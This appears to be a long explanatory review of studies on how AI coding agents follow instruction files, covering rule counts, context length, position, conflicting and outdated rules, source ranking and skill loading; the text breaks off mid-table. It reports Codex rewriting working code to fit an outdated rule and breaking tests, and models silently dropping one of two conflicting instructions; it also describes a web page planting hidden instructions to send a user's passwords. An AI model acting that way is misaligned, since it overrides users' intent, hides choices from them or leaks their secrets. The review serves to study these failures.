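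In some tests, the longer lists contain rules that contradict each other. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave models up to 20 rules drawn at random from a pool of 22. As the number of rules rose from one to 20, per-rule adherence fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. But 15 of the 231 possible pairs of rules are impossible to follow together, and a 20-rule prompt contains about 12 of those pairs on average. The rule with the most conflicts requires answers in JSON, a strict data format that is incompatible with nine of the other rules, such as those asking for particular headings. In a typical 20-rule prompt, a model that follows the JSON rule has to break about eight others. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how adding compatible rules affects adherence.

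A model may break the 79-character rule because it lost track of the rule or because it couldn't follow it along with the others. Whoever wrote the rule sees the same result either way, but the fix depends on the cause. If several rules compete for the same paragraph, deleting unrelated rules from elsewhere in the file won't help.

### Rules that leave each other alone

Kutomanov designed a test in which following one rule never makes another harder to follow. The model receives a meaningless stream of short nouns and has to copy it with certain words replaced. Under a rule such as `lake -> stone`, it must write "stone" wherever "lake" appears. No rule applies to a replacement word. Each request has exactly one correct answer, and code compares the model's output with it word by word. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 2,958 such requests containing 642,430 words to replace.

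Even here, adding rules reduced adherence. Kutomanov measured the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong replacements. For the rule at position r in a list of m rules, the loss compared with a single rule is approximately:

loss = 0.43 · log₂ m + 0.041 · (r^0.74 − 1)

Under the first term, doubling the number of rules lowers the log-odds of following each one by 0.43, which would reduce adherence from 98% to 97%, or from 80% to 72%. The second term is an extra penalty for rules further down the list. It was negligible for the first eight rules and reached about one unit of log-odds for those between the 65th and the 128th. If developers add rules at the bottom of a list, the new ones would be followed least, but the old ones would also be followed less than before.

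How often the rules applied affected accuracy much more than how many rules there were. With eight rules and a text containing only the eight words to be replaced, GPT-4o mini got about half of the replacements right. With eight rules and a longer text containing 64 different words, most of which it could copy unchanged, it got nearly all the replacements right. Going from very rare replacements to replacing every word lowered the log-odds of success by about 9.4, while going from one rule to 128 lowered them by about three. In a third of the requests, the model also skipped lines or stopped early. This happened more often in long texts with many replacements, but the number of rules made no difference when the length of the text and the share of words to be replaced were the same.

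From these results Kutomanov calculates an "instruction capacity" for GPT-4o mini of about 37–38 rules at 95% adherence, with a margin of error of five or six, or 18–19 if every word has to be replaced. Under the lightest possible load, GPT-4o mini starts 13.8 units of log-odds above the 95% level. Each added rule narrows this gap, both by lengthening the list and through its own late position, and Kutomanov defines the capacity as the number of rules that closes it. This definition differs from the length of list at which adherence falls to 95%.

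By the 37th rule, lengthening the list has used about two units and the position penalties about 11. But the 11 is a sum of penalties, and no single replacement incurs all of them. According to the formula, even the last rule in a list of 38 loses less than three units. Under the lightest load, adherence to that last rule would still be far above 95%, and would remain so well beyond 128 rules, the longest list in the fit. The capacity might be useful for comparing models, but it isn't a limit on how many rules to write. So far it has been estimated for only one model, and Kutomanov doesn't assume that others behave the same way.

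Adding constraints does not always lower adherence in image tasks either. For a presentation at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Vasileva also had ten vision models make selections from computer-generated scenes under one to eight constraints. As the number of constraints rose, adherence fell in four models much as it does with text, but levelled off or improved in the other six. It barely fell in models that perceived the scenes accurately.

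### Thousands of keywords, but not 80 mixed rules

Vasileva tested all four of the newer models from Arize's rerun, so a difference in models doesn't explain the gap between Arize's results and those for mixed rules.

| Model | Required words included (Arize) | Mixed rules followed, averaged over 1–12 rules (Vasileva) | Shortest list with under half of answers flawless (Vasileva) |
|---|---|---|---|
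| GPT-5.5 | 99% of 5,000 | 79.8% | 7 rules |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of 5,000 | 67.0% | 6 rules |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly all of up to 5,000 | 42.1% | 4 rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Just over half of 2,000 | 22.4% | 3 rules |

Formatting problems probably lowered the mixed-rule scores of Gemini and DeepSeek. Both often left out the tags meant to mark their final answer, and when they did, the code scored the whole response, including any stray reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Claude mostly used the tags.

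The two tests count success differently. A report with 99% of 5,000 required words is still missing about 50, so GPT-5.5 would score close to zero at that length on all-rules adherence, the measure on which Eliav's models scored zero at 80 rules. But the difference in scoring can't fully explain the gap between the results, because Arize's newer models included every word in lists of 500, a perfect score on either measure.

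The rest is probably due to the rules themselves. A required word can go almost anywhere, and nothing the model writes later can undo it. The report can also grow to make room for more words. But the model has to keep to an exact number of words or paragraphs until the last sentence, and any sentence it adds to follow another rule can break that count. Eliav's essays combine both kinds of rule, with up to 155 required or banned words and a fixed range for the length. The same required words would be much easier to include in a report with no length limit.

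A project's instruction file differs considerably from what these experiments tested. Its rules on commits, tests and databases mostly concern different steps of the work, somewhat like Kutomanov's replacements, and many don't apply in a given session. But a dozen rules on how to write a pull-request description all apply to one short text. These experiments suggest that adding a thirteenth rule to that dozen is more likely to cause trouble than adding a rule about something else.

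## How surrounding text and position affect a single instruction

An instruction file can get longer without gaining any rules. Suppose a file contains the rule "Run the tests before committing", and a team adds a page on the history of its payments service. The page contains no instructions, so it can't conflict with the rule or give the agent more to do. If the agent then runs the tests less often, the extra text must be the cause.

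### Why more text could weaken a rule

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. Before producing the next token, the model gives every earlier token a score for how relevant it is at that point. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%, and takes in information from each token in proportion to its weight. The conversion, called softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total. If one relevant token has a score of s and n other tokens all score zero, then:

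weight of the relevant token = e^s / (e^s + n)

With s = 5, the weight falls quickly as text accumulates:

| Other tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Score needed to keep the weight at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 9.6 |

Each time the amount of text grows tenfold, s must rise by 2.3 to keep the weight steady. The page of history makes little difference on this scale. In Anthropic's example, a Claude Code session starts with 7,850 tokens. Adding 1,000 more would lower the weight from 1.9% to 1.6%, and s would have to rise by 0.12 to make up for it. If the agent instead reads files and command output until the window holds 100,000 tokens, s would have to rise by 2.5. If attention gets spread too thin, most of the effect should come from what the agent reads as it works, not from the instruction file.

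Anthropic describes this as an "attention budget" that every new token depletes, and expects performance to decline gradually rather than collapse. But the formula leaves out that real models repeat the calculation in many parallel "heads" and through many layers, and one head that reliably attends to the rule may be enough. Training can also sharpen attention by raising the scores of relevant tokens and pushing those of irrelevant ones well below zero, where they hardly count. And a weight of 1.5% doesn't mean a 1.5% chance of following the rule. The formula shows why longer text might do harm, but the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments.

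### Beginning, middle and end

Early experiments found that the position of information strongly affected models' accuracy. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10 to 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that passage around. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88% of the questions correctly when it received only the right passage, and 56% when it received no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it did worse than with none.

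*Found in the Middle* (2024) reports a similar U-shape in a model's average attention weights. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) finds the U-shape in untrained versions of Qwen2 and GPT-2, and attributes it to how the models are built. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so information from the start of a prompt can reach the end by far more routes than information from later on. The last token has a direct route because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. Tokens in the middle have neither advantage. Training could still offset the U-shape.

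Later models seem less sensitive to position, at least in simple searches. In *Context Rot* (2025), Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models and found that they retrieved a fact hidden in a long text about equally well from any of 11 positions. Position did matter when the models had to copy thousands of repeated words with one odd word among them. They were most likely to put the odd word in the right place if it came near the beginning.

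The U-shape would mostly favor instruction files, because coding agents load them near the start of the window. Once a session reaches 100,000 tokens, those first 7,850 tokens all lie within its first 8%, so moving a rule from the middle of the file to the top hardly changes its position in the window.

The part of the prompt that contains the rule may matter more. In his test with 160 rules, Eliav moved the whole list from the system prompt to the user's message. Per-rule adherence rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and fell by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compares identical instructions about how to carry out a task in different parts of the prompt. Models complied 26% of the time when the instruction was in a tool's description and 65% when the prompt repeated it. But the instruction's content explained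 four times as much of the variation in compliance as its position.

### Longer text around the same fact

The usual test of long inputs is to hide a sentence in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model about it. Many models do this almost perfectly, partly because the question and the sentence share words. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that clue. In one example, the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model has to know that the opera house is there. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half their scores on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

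For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, Modarressi and colleagues also varied how closely the question matched the hidden sentence:

| Question | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the same words as the hidden sentence | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Needs one inference (the opera house is in Dresden) | 84% | 73% | 56% |
| Needs two inferences (Dresden is in Saxony) | 57% | 43% | 26% |
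| Needs two inferences, with four names to choose from | 96% | 95% | 87% |

Length had no effect when the question and the hidden sentence shared the same words, and it had much less effect when the question listed possible answers. Another test kept the hidden sentence close to the question, within the last 2,000 tokens, and lengthened only the text before it. Scores on questions that required two inferences still fell. Reasoning in writing before answering helped, but on the ten hardest combinations of fact and question, the score of OpenAI's o1 still fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31% at 32,000 tokens.

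Instructions also differ in whether they share words with the task at hand. "Run the tests before committing" shares a word with the `git commit` command that the agent is about to type, but the rule to test payments code with `make test-payments` has no words in common with a change to a shared date function that the payments service uses. If following instructions is similar to answering questions, surrounding text should reduce compliance with the payments rule more than with the commit rule.

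Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in their 18 models. When they kept the question and hidden fact the same but added irrelevant text, accuracy fell, and it fell faster when the question and the fact were less alike. They also gave models questions about old chats, either with the full history of about 113,000 tokens or with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer when unsure. The researchers work for Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so benefits if people distrust long prompts, but other groups have reported similar declines. *LoongRL* (2025) reports that when inputs grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, scores on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, fell from 97% to 65% for OpenAI's o3-mini and from 98% to 85% for DeepSeek-R1.

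Most of these models are now well out of date, but small recent ones still do badly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scores 31% at 4,000 tokens and 4% at 32,000. The paper's proposed change to how models encode position raises these scores to 38% and 8%. Results from models this small are weak evidence about the models people use as coding agents.

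Eliav's second experiment, from July 2026, is more informative. He generated an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have seen the facts in training. He gave five models extracts of roughly 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, in four formats, and asked about particular entries by name. Up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered 98–100% of the questions correctly in every format. Beyond that, the results varied:

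| Model | Length of extract | Facts recalled, worst to best format | Refusals when the question contained a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 128,000 | 38–87% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256,000 | 85–97% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 512,000 | 67–87% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 256,000 | 90–95% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 512,000 | 93–100% | 25% |

The lowest score, Haiku's 38%, was for plain text, the shortest of the four formats at about 94,000 tokens. Each recall score is based on only 20 questions, each asked three times, so small differences mean little. The last column is for questions that stated a wrong figure and asked whether it was right. Models almost never agreed with the false claim, but they increasingly replied that they lacked the information. Haiku did so 70% of the time at 64,000 tokens, even though it still recalled facts almost perfectly at that length.

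These questions are the easy kind that NoLiMa was designed to avoid, because they name the entry. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the flagship models released since.

### When the model can find the text but not use it

All these results could come from models failing to find the right sentence. To rule that out, Du, Tian and colleagues put a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025). They separately asked the models to recite the problem and question word for word. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering the problems was still 24% lower than on the short versions.

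They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, which usually reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model gave it no attention. This returned n in the softmax formula to its value in the short prompt, leaving only the distance between the list and the question changed. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell from 97% to 47%, and that of Mistral 7B, another small model, fell from 66% to 32%.

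Diluted attention therefore can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models with biases about position. Anthropic similarly says that training data contains more short texts than long ones, so models get less practice at connecting distant parts of a text. But accuracy also fell by up to 20% when the problem was right next to the question and all the blank space came before them, so distance isn't the whole explanation either.

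Performance fell much less in larger models. With up to 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any of the four tasks, and none on the addition task. Du and colleagues didn't check whether GPT-4o could still recite the problems, so its small losses might be ordinary retrieval failures.

### Similar text does more harm

The content of the added text can matter as much as its length. Tokens that look as relevant as the right one draw attention away from it, a problem called interference. The softmax formula shows why sharper attention wouldn't solve this. Suppose training has raised s to 12, so that the relevant token gets 62% of the weight among 100,000 irrelevant ones. If nine other tokens also score 12, its weight drops to 9%. Deleting all 100,000 irrelevant tokens would raise that only to 10%.

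Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, borrowed a test of interference from psychology. Models read a stream of updates, similar to successive blood-pressure readings for a patient, and had to report the latest value in each category. The values were words, with up to 46 categories and up to 400 values in each. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. The models' mistakes were mostly outdated values from the same category, and telling the models to ignore earlier values hardly helped.

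More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version that kept the length constant. The stream always contained 46 categories with a fixed number of values each, and only the number of categories the model had to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two categories to less than 5% with 46, a drop that length can't explain. But the outdated values were in the text every time, so this version increased the number of things to keep track of, which is more like adding rules than adding background.

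Other experiments changed the added text itself:

- Modarressi and colleagues inserted one irrelevant sentence that contained the key word from the question. GPT-4o had stayed above 85% of its short-text score up to 8,000 tokens, and now did so only up to 1,000.
- Hong and colleagues added sentences that nearly answered the question, such as advice from a professor when the question was about advice from a classmate. One such sentence lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further.
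- *UNREAL* (2026) compares equal numbers of related and random passages. The related ones lowered NoLiMa scores more, and the difference grew as the number of passages increased.

A page of company history probably interferes less with a testing rule than a page on how another service runs its tests. But even unrelated text can have some effect. All 18 models that Hong and colleagues tested did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

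Among 30 open models, Wang and Sun found that larger models resisted interference better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference.

### Do models have a working memory like ours?

Wang and Sun compare this limit to human working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at once. Other researchers have made the comparison using the n-back task, in which a person sees a series of items and says whether each one matches the item n steps earlier. Kutomanov's review of this work describes an experiment in which Gong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had a limit very similar to the human one. Rewording the instructions didn't remove it. Gong and Zhang later trained small models on the task and found that the models' attention became more spread out as n increased.

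The similarity may be superficial. A person doing the task has to remember items that have disappeared, but a model still has the whole series in its context window. Its wrong answers may come from miscounting the steps or misunderstanding the task. The limits also differ greatly in other tests. Kutomanov cites a psychological estimate that people can hold about four items in mind. The larger models in Wang and Sun's test reported the latest value in all 46 categories without error when each category had only three values. As interference increased, their accuracy kept falling, whereas human recall typically levels off. We therefore can't infer from the human estimate how many rules to give an agent.

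### From answering questions to obeying rules

Most of these experiments measure whether a model can answer a question about a text. The question specifies what to look for at the moment the model needs the information. The model has to apply a standing instruction like "never use exclamation marks" to every sentence it writes, without any such reminder.

A model can also break a rule that it can restate. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models restated their task's constraints with 97.3% accuracy at the end of a conversation, yet their work often violated them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) likewise treats retrieving a constraint as necessary but not sufficient for following it. Good scores on long-document tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow its instructions.

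Bad scores don't prove that an agent will disobey its instructions, either. An agent may run the tests out of habit, even if it has lost track of the rule. Following a rule can also produce reminders of it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents in long sessions kept doing what they had been told to do but increasingly did what they had been told not to. The paper mainly attributes this to falling attention to the original instructions. But an agent that adds a required line to every answer soon has many copies of that line in its context, while avoiding a phrase adds no such reminder. The experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

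The most direct test would give a model one rule and add text without instructions while keeping the task the same. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) comes fairly close. Models had to follow a formatting rule while doing another task, which in one version was summarising a long news article. Making the rule more prominent in the prompt improved compliance by 13–21% in that version, more than in any other, as one would expect if the article had made the rule easier to miss. But summarising an article is also more work than answering a short question, so the length of the text may not be the only cause.

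In real coding work, *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable effect from the size of an instruction file or a rule's position in it. That is compatible with the long-text results, because instruction files are short by comparison. A file of 3,010 words, longer than about 90% of those in Zarzycki's census, is about 4,000 tokens. Eliav's models recalled facts almost perfectly from texts 16 times as long.

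## Conflicting and outdated instructions

A rule can fail because another rule gets in its way, however short the file is. A list of k rules contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, so the opportunities for conflict grow faster than the list itself. Suppose one pair in every 1,000 conflicts:

| Rules | Pairs | Expected conflicts | Chance that a given rule conflicts with another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 0.05 | 1% |
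| 39 | 741 | 0.7 | 4% |
| 160 | 12,720 | 13 | 15% |

The median file in Chakrabarti's data had 39 rules, and the longest list Eliav tested had 160. Going from 39 to 160 makes the list four times as long but produces 17 times as many conflicts.

Conflicts in real files probably grow more slowly than the number of pairs of rules. A rule about database migrations is unlikely to clash with one about commit messages, and developers can avoid contradicting the rules they remember. But at ten seconds per pair, someone who inherits a file would need about two hours to check 741 pairs and about 35 hours to check 12,720.

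Some rules contradict each other, such as a limit of 50 words and a minimum of 150, so an agent has to break one of them. Others only compete for the same space or style, which makes a breach more likely. A pull-request description can be brief and still include a full test plan, for example, but following both rules is harder than following either one. An outdated rule may be compatible with everything else in the file and conflict only with the project. "Use print() for progress messages" is correct until the team switches its code to logging. After that, an agent that follows the rule perfectly will write code that doesn't match the rest of the project.

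### Rules that compete

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, tried to measure how much rules compete with each other. They gave models 538 questions, each with ten rules that code could check, such as avoiding commas or writing at least 50 words. Their program rejected combinations it recognised as contradictory. They then removed rules at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two, so the questions and the average mix of rules stayed the same. Llama 3.3 70B followed each rule 88% of the time with two rules and 66% with ten. Mixtral 8x7B fell from 56% to 39%.

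To find out whether competition explained the drop, Elder and colleagues tested every pair of rules in each prompt separately. The conflict score of a prompt with k rules is:

conflict score = (1/k) · Σ cᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j with i ≠ j

Here cᵢⱼ is how often the model breaks at least one of the rules i and j when it receives only those two. The average score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten, which Elder and colleagues take as evidence that conflict contributes to the decline. But for a list of k rules, the formula adds up k(k−1) terms and divides by only k, so the score rises with the length of the list even if the average pair is no harder to follow. Dividing the published scores by k−1 gives the average per pair, which stays between 0.22 and 0.24 at every length.

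The score also counts failures unrelated to conflict. If a model often breaks a rule even when given no other, every pair containing that rule gets a high score. A model that breaks each of two unrelated rules 12% of the time will break at least one of them in 23% of its answers, which is close to Llama's result.

Among prompts with two rules, the correlation between conflict score and adherence was −0.79, so the score accounts for about 62% of the variation between prompts. A strong correlation is expected there, because with two rules the score comes from almost the same test as adherence. With ten rules the correlation was −0.37, so the score accounts for about 14% of the variation. These figures compare prompts with the same number of rules, so they don't measure how much of the drop from 88% to 66% is due to conflict. Elder and colleagues suggest that the number of rules itself also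 lowers adherence, and that some conflicts involve three rules at once, such as limits on words, sentences and words per sentence.

The researchers also tested whether models could correct their answers afterwards. In the most successful method, the model wrote five revisions and a judge model picked the one that seemed to follow the most rules. This raised Llama's adherence with ten rules from 66% to 70%. With two rules, the largest gain was seven percentage points, for Mixtral 8x22B. When code picked the revision instead, Llama reached 75%, so the judge's mistakes eliminated about half of the possible gain. Revising an answer worked better than picking the best of five fresh ones. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may revise better.

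### Which rules interfere

Anand and Chattaraj separated conflict from ordinary difficulty more cleanly in their test of up to 20 stacked rules. For each pair, they compared the share of answers that followed both rules with the share they would expect if the rules had no effect on each other:

interaction = P(A and B) − P(A) · P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the success rates of the two rules when the model receives each one alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, some of the strongest interactions were between rules that are possible to follow together:

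| Pair of rules | Each alone | Expected together | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five bullet points; a section listing assumptions | 100%, 100% | 100% | 0% |
| At most 50 words; a reasoning section before the answer | 100%, 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Three numbered citations; at least two named sources | 90%, 85% | 77% | 5% |

In the first case, the model presumably listed its assumptions as extra bullet points. Of the 216 pairs of rules that could be followed together, 26 did significantly worse than expected, but 42 did better than expected. Pairing helped most when one of the rules was to name sources, perhaps because other rules required sections where the sources could go. Adding a rule can therefore make an older one easier to follow.

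With five rules, all three models in the study followed 82–85% of them. With 16, Sonnet followed 62%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 54% and GPT-5-mini 26%. The impossible pairs limit how many rules a model can follow. In an average 20-rule prompt, a model that always obeys the rule to answer in JSON can follow at most about 58% of the rules. If it breaks that rule whenever doing so lets it follow more of the others, it can follow up to about 82%. Contradictions could therefore account for most of Sonnet's decline to 60%, but not for GPT-5-mini's to 20%. GPT-5-mini also had the fewest conflicting pairs, and Anand and Chattaraj attribute its decline to the accumulation of rules. On coding tasks it did about as well as Sonnet, so its weakness depends on the task.

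Anand and Chattaraj then had Sonnet rewrite each list once, before any model used it. Sonnet was told to keep every rule, but it grouped them by type, merged those that overlapped and noted which should take priority when two conflicted. Across lists of eight to 20 rules, the rewritten versions raised adherence by 11.0 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini. Sonnet's own adherence fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. Reordering the rules or padding the list with extra text barely helped the two weaker models, so the gain seems to come from the rewriting itself.

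Anand and Chattaraj think a strong model already groups the rules and settles their priority as it reads, so spelling this out helps only weaker models. They didn't test this directly. Sonnet may instead have had little room to improve, because it already scored close to the maximum possible for a model that obeys the JSON rule. Even after the rewriting, GPT-5-mini followed just 32% of the rules in the longest lists.

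### Models often settle conflicts silently

People who give a model contradictory instructions may never learn that they conflict. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized models with two opposing personas of equal standing, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. The models raised the conflict in 96% of their answers when asked whether the personas were compatible. When given an ordinary task, they didn't mention it in half of their answers, and in 45% they followed one persona and dropped the other.

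When instructions conflict, which one a model follows can depend on their order. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on incompatible instructions, for example about how to format the names in a file. When both instructions were in the same message and a model followed one of them, it followed the first 72–95% of the time, depending on the model. When they were in separate messages, that fell to 23–63%. By a keyword count, at most 3% of the replies mentioned the conflict.

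Claude Code puts the user's instruction file before the project's file in the same message. If Claude behaved like these open models, it would usually follow a personal preference over a contradictory project rule. But Laddha and colleagues didn't test Claude, and in one test with a coding agent, a contradictory file made no measurable difference.

### Ranking instructions by source

AI companies try to settle many conflicts in advance by ranking the sources of instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order that OpenAI trains its models to follow: system messages first, then developer messages, user messages and finally the output of tools. The model should treat each source's instructions as a filter on its possible answers:

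Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any answers remain, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

B₀ is the set of all possible answers, and Cᵢ is the set of answers that follow the instructions from the source at rank i. If the developer requires JSON and the user asks for short answers, the model must do both. If the user asks for plain prose instead, no answer can satisfy both the developer and the user, so the model ignores the user's request.

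The ranking is mainly a security measure. An agent may open a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's passwords to a stranger. Since the page arrives as tool output, a model that follows the ranking ignores them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some. When messages of equal rank conflict, the later one takes precedence, but this rule doesn't resolve a contradiction between two lines of the same file. OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026 with one with an updated order of authority, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

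Models don't always follow the ranking. In experiments by Laddha and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen models mostly ignored a policy at the start of the system message when a later message contradicted it. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were trained on the ranking, mostly followed the policy in the replies where they took any action.

### Obeying a file that is out of date

The ranking may also explain why coding agents follow instructions that no longer fit the project. An instruction file reaches the model in a user message, but existing code reaches it only as tool output, when the agent opens a file. If the two disagree, the instruction file ranks higher.

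Such disagreements are common because developers keep changing the code but seldom delete old rules. Xu and Wu cite a study by Treude and Baltes in which a program checked the instruction files of 356 public repositories. In 23% of the repositories, it flagged references to code that no longer existed. For 24 days, the AGENTS.md file in OpenAI's own Codex repository contained an instruction to update a deleted document.

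To measure the effect, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. In each one, the existing code consistently used one set of conventions and the instruction file required another, for instance `print` instead of logging. They swapped the two conventions in about half of the cases, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the results. Two agents each added a feature that involved four or five choices between the conventions. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice without and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement.

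| | Claude Code (Sonnet 5.5) | Codex (GPT-6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that mentioned the mismatch, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

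The sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4% for the two agents combined. Without it, Claude Code noticed the mismatch almost every time but still followed the file. Codex changed working code to match the outdated rules in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them. With the sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, both reported the conflicts they found in every run, and all the tests passed.

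Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found that agents preferred a written standard to contradictory code in all 39 of their trials, whether there were four conflicts or ten. This held even when the standard required worse code, such as storing amounts of money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors. They left open whether the agents preferred the standard because of its authority, its form or the order in which they read things.

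Xu and Wu attribute the agents' preference for the outdated file to the ranking by source. Their added sentence about priority reversed the outcome without changing the file or its place in the prompt, as expected if rank were the cause. But a clear instruction about priority might have worked whatever the reason for that preference. The file also stated its rules as commands, while the code only showed examples, and this difference may also explain the preference. Researchers could separate these explanations by delivering the same rules as tool output, or by pasting the code into the user's message.

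The ranking doesn't strictly require this behaviour either. Under the 2025 Model Spec, an instruction doesn't apply if the model suspects it is mistaken. But the agents had little reason to suspect a mistake. The same mismatch arises when a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't converted its old code yet, and then the file is right. One of Claude Code's replies took this view and said the existing modules went against CLAUDE.md. Xu and Wu's sentence only changes which source the agent follows by default. It doesn't help the agent tell the two situations apart, so it would probably cause mistakes in projects where the code is out of date. They tested only projects where the file was out of date.

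### When high adherence is the problem

Codex's 93.9% is an excellent score for per-rule adherence. The agents in these experiments did what the file required, but they did worse at the user's actual goal, a feature that fits the existing project. A count of broken rules would miss this failure. Someone who looks only at the bad results might conclude that the agent had ignored its instructions, and add another rule or repeat the old one more forcefully.

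A longer file makes this failure more likely, even if the extra rules don't make the agent follow the others less. If each rule had a 1% chance of going out of date in a given month, the chance that at least one would do so that month would be 10% for a file with ten rules and 32% for a file with 39. An agent that follows instructions more reliably is also more likely to act on an outdated rule.

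Deleting an outdated rule helps, but correcting it helps more. Mohammadi and colleagues compared three versions of the same coding tasks, in which the existing code always showed the better approach. The agents chose that approach every time when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard was outdated. The code's example alone was therefore a much weaker guide than a correct rule.

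## Choosing the right skill, tool or memory from a large store

A developer can shorten an instruction file by moving procedures into skills and leaving corrections to a memory system. The agent then receives each item only when a task seems to call for it, which saves space in the context window and keeps rules for different jobs separate. But the agent, or the program around it, has to pick the right item from a store, and it may pick the wrong one or none.

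The chance that an agent follows a rule because it has read it is the product of three chances:

adherence = P(loaded) · P(recognised, once loaded) · P(carried out, once recognised)

For a rule in an instruction file, the first factor is normally close to 1. For a rule in a skill, it is the chance that the model opens the skill. Suppose a skill for changing payments code contains the rule to test with `make test-payments`, and the team's library grows from 5 skills to 50. With invented numbers, the result might be:

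| Skills in the library | Loaded | Recognised | Carried out | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 50 | 70% | 95% | 90% | 60% |

Adherence drops by 21 percentage points even though the agent follows the rule as often as before when it opens the skill. Wording the rule more forcefully wouldn't fix this, because the agent doesn't open the skill in 30% of cases. Even if it followed the rule every time it opened the skill, adherence would reach only 67%.

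The formula also gives a break-even point for moving a rule into a skill. In this example, the agent follows the rule 86% of the time once it opens the skill. If it would follow the same rule 75% of the time in a long instruction file, the skill works better only if the agent opens it in at least 88% of the cases where it applies.

### How a description gets a skill opened

Until the model opens a skill, it sees only the name and short description, so the description has to contain something the model can match to a request. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) gives "Handles releases" as an example of a description that is too vague. A better one mentions drafting release notes from merged pull requests and lists occasions for using the skill, such as updating a changelog. Claude Code lets a skill's author turn off automatic loading for actions the model should never start on its own judgement,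 so that the agent uses the skill only when someone calls it by name.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Use*, measured opening a skill and following it separately. They gave eight models 177 tasks, each of which called for one of 79 real skills, and ran every model in both Claude Code and Codex. Four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Steps followed once open, Claude Code | Opened the skill, Codex | Steps followed once open, Codex |
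|---|---|---|---|---|
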